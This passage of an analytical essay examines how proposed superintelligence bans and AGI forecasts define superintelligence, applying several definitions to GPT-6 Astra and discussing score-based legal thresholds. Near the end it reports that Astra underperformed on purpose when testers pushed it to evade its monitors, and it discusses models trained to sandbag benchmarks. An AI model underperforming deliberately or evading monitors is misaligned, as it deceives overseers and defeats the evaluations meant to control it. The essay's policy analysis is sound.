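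In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. This narrower bill would still need to define that term, which the existing bill uses once and never defines, according to Reason.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal and British bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defined artificial superintelligence in an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced on 29 September 2025 (LegisLetter, *S. 2938*). Their definition uses almost the same comparison with people as the Sanders-Casar summary, but requires a system to match or exceed people in *most* domains or tasks. The system must also be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, and potentially be able to change itself in ways that could escape human control.

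A system has to meet all three conditions of the Hawley-Blumenthal definition. Suppose a machine answers any scientific question better than the best scientists but does nothing until asked and cannot alter itself. It would pass the Sanders-Casar performance test but fail the Hawley-Blumenthal definition. Each test that lawmakers add makes a ban broader if the tests are joined with "or" and narrower if they are joined with "and".

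A vague definition is also less of a problem in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because the bill's main purpose is to gather information. The text on Congress.wiki describes a testing program that would give Congress the data it needs to oversee AI. If officials wrongly suspect that a system is close to superintelligence, it undergoes some unnecessary testing.

The British bill covers systems that can seriously damage the country's security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". It makes no comparison with human performance. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the risk of extinction from AI, drafted the bill and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it.

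| Bill | Comparison with people | Breadth | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar, performance test | Match or exceed | A broad range of domains or tasks | None |
| Sanders-Casar, disempowerment test | None | None | Could disempower humanity |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | Match or exceed | Most domains or tasks | Works autonomously and might escape control by changing itself |
| British | None | None | Could seriously damage national security by defeating human authorities |

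The British definition is close to what its supporters fear. Sobel told Parliament that a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". But the definition might cover a program that could only disable police and military networks, which nobody would ordinarily call superintelligent, and it would exclude a machine that outperformed every scientist but could not defeat the authorities.

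None of the three bills is likely to become law soon. The Senate sent the Hawley-Blumenthal bill to a committee on the day it was introduced. The Sanders-Casar bill faces a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules, and bills from individual British MPs rarely pass without the government's support.

### Why a forecast needs a rule of resolution

Suppose a forecaster said in 2026 that there was an 80% chance of superintelligence by 2035. By then, a system proves theorems that no mathematician can follow but still runs a school badly. Forecasting contests often grade such predictions with the Brier score

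$$(p - o)^2$$

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the judges decide that the system is superintelligent, the forecaster scores 0.04, which is excellent. If they decide that it isn't, the same forecast scores 0.64, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%. The grade depends entirely on what "superintelligence" means.

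A rule of resolution settles in advance what evidence will count, who will judge it and when. The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, used a milestone that comes close to such a rule. Participants estimated when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median estimate was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting contests.

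If a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of reaching the milestone by the end of the century, and gives 2050 as the median date assuming it is reached by then, the overall chance of reaching it by 2050 is 30%.

This milestone specifies the reference group and the breadth, and it compares AI with how professionals performed in 2025. Checking it would still take about 11,600 people, because confirming the 90th percentile requires about 29 in each of 400 occupations. In practice, judges would have to rely on a sample of occupations or on signs such as what employers buy. A system could also miss the milestone by falling short in a single occupation. One that surpassed the best person in 390 of the 400 occupations could arguably satisfy Bostrom's "virtually all" and still not reach it.

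### One survey with dates 69 years apart

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of forecasting methods, compares two answers from one large survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

Sarma and colleagues explain the gap between the two forecast dates by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. This can't be the whole explanation, because researchers were told in both survey questions, one about tasks and the other about occupations, to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that did every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, and the two dates should be close. People may picture "every task" as a list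 of separate exercises and "every occupation" as nurses and plumbers losing their work.

Sarma and colleagues found that even when the definition stays the same, framing the question differently can move estimates by 10 to 15 years. Estimates also moved between surveys. Compared with a survey from a year earlier, the median date for AI doing every task was 13 years closer, and the median for full automation was 48 years closer. A headline such as "experts expect AGI in 2047" therefore means little without the question and the year of the survey. The superforecasters' median is also 2047, but only by coincidence, since their milestone leaves out physical work.

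Definitions don't explain all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing. A clear resolution rule doesn't make them agree, but it lets people check later who was right. The field has few resolved forecasts so far, which the review lists as one of its main weaknesses.

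AI systems often reach the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years, so a score chosen in 2026, though anyone can check it, may be far too low to mark superintelligence in 2035. For government planning, Sarma and colleagues prefer triggers tied to work, such as AI that completes, without help, software projects lasting several weeks, or AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. The second trigger would need a definition of "substantially", but an official could get the evidence from companies' records.

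### Who decides whether a system qualifies

Aguilera Briones proposed a method for settling disputes over whether AGI has arrived. It sorts definitions by what they count as an achievement, such as doing tasks, replacing workers or learning efficiently, then scores each kind on five criteria for how useful it is in settling public claims. Each definition has to state which people it compares the machine with, on which tasks and under what conditions, because those choices largely determine the verdict.

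The method also includes an audit of who wrote the definition, who would profit from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, who checks the certificate, and who may revise the definition later. A company's interest in the result is a good reason to have someone else apply its definition, though it doesn't make the definition wrong.

Aguilera Briones tried the method on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks:

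| Kind of definition | Was the claim upheld? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Replacement of workers | Undecided without evidence from the labor market |
| Levels of capability | No |
| Psychometric profile | No |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | No |

On Google DeepMind's scale, the language models of the time were only "Emerging AGI", the lowest level for general systems. The psychometric and capability definitions gave the same result here because both required more than a lead on many tasks.

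These verdicts used evidence from 2024 and 2025, and newer results could change some of them. The verdict on learning relied on poor results on an ARC-AGI test, but GPT-6 Astra has since scored nearly perfectly on a later version. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions and scored them alone, and calls for others to repeat the scoring, which would show whether different judges using the method reach the same verdict.

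The audit is also useful for the bills. ControlAI wrote the British definition and wants a ban, so a court or regulator without a stake in the result should decide which systems meet the definition. The Sanders-Casar bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of expert advisers, to enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The department would presumably also have to decide whether a system was a superintelligence, and developers would want a way to appeal before their work was destroyed.

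### Four definitions applied to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is a good test case because it is public and the evidence about it is unusually varied. It solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier but did not meet the standard for human staff on Epoch AI's office tasks.

One option in the Manifold poll defines superintelligence as an IQ above 250. No IQ test reports scores that high, so no IQ test can show whether Astra meets this definition.

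Whether Astra meets the Sanders-Casar performance test depends on who counts as "human". Astra far outperforms a typical adult in mathematics, programming and science, which most people would call a broad range. If the law means skilled professionals, lawyers defending Astra could point to its poor office work. Prosecutors would reply that it still matches professionals in several fields, and would quote Brockman.

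Whether Astra meets the British definition depends on its hacking ability, which OpenAI rates "Critical". A prosecutor could argue that a model able to attack well-protected critical systems can make the authorities who rely on them ineffective. The defense could answer that officials can disconnect a computer and keep governing, so breaking into their systems would not necessarily make them ineffective.

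Astra most clearly falls short of the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone, which requires performance above the 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation. Its office work was below the standard for ordinary staff at one research organization.

| Definition | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| IQ above 250 | None possible | No test reports such a score |
| Sanders-Casar performance test | Yes, if "human" means a typical adult; otherwise disputed | The reference group |
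| British bill | Disputed | Whether breaking into critical systems defeats the authorities |
| Forecasting Research Institute milestone | No | It falls short in some office jobs |

Nobody has to dispute a single fact about Astra to get these different answers.

### Whether a number would make the law easier to apply

Suppose Congress replaced the performance test with a ban on any system that scores above 180 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 174. Developers would know the limit in advance, and officials with the same test results would reach the same verdict. This would improve on the phrase "a broad range of domains or tasks", especially in a criminal law.

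But a ban would give developers a reason to score low, whereas most worries about cheating on tests concern inflated scores, such as those of models that have memorized the answers. A company might train its model to make mistakes on the benchmarks in the index. It might also keep the model away from testers, since a model with fewer than four usable benchmark results gets no score. Inspectors would have to choose the tests, keep them secret and run them on the full system. They would also have to detect models that underperform on purpose, as Astra did when its testers pushed it to evade its monitors.

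Measurement error would cause wrong verdicts even if everyone were honest. If scores had a standard error of three points (an illustrative figure), a system whose true score is 182 would have a 25% chance of scoring below 180 and escaping the ban. If its developer could take five independent tests and submit the lowest result, the chance would rise to 77%. To catch 95% of the systems whose true score is exactly 180, Congress would have to lower the legal line to about 175. But then about half of the systems with a true score of 175 would be banned, although they are five points below the level Congress wanted to ban.

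Florida used to refuse to hear further evidence of intellectual disability from prisoners facing execution if they had scored above 70 on an IQ test. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected that rule, partly because it ignored the tests' margin of error. The Court required that prisoners whose scores fell within the margin be allowed to present other evidence, such as how they coped with daily life. A law that defined superintelligence by an index score would similarly need to allow evidence about what the system can do, which would bring back some of the judgment the score was meant to remove.

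A general score could also miss the systems that worry lawmakers most. A model trained mainly for cyberattacks might score 140 on the index and be more dangerous than a model that scores 181 and excels at mathematics. The score would work better as a trigger for compulsory testing, much as the 2025 draft agreement uses computing power to decide which projects need approval. Systems above a set score would have to be tested for particular abilities, and a suspected hacking model could be tested whatever its score.

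Those abilities can also be defined numerically. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up its own development requires progress at five times the pace of 2024, sustained for several months. If Congress wrote that figure into the bill in place of "greatly accelerate", the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic would fall below it. This would settle how much acceleration counts as great, though the parties could still argue about how to measure progress.
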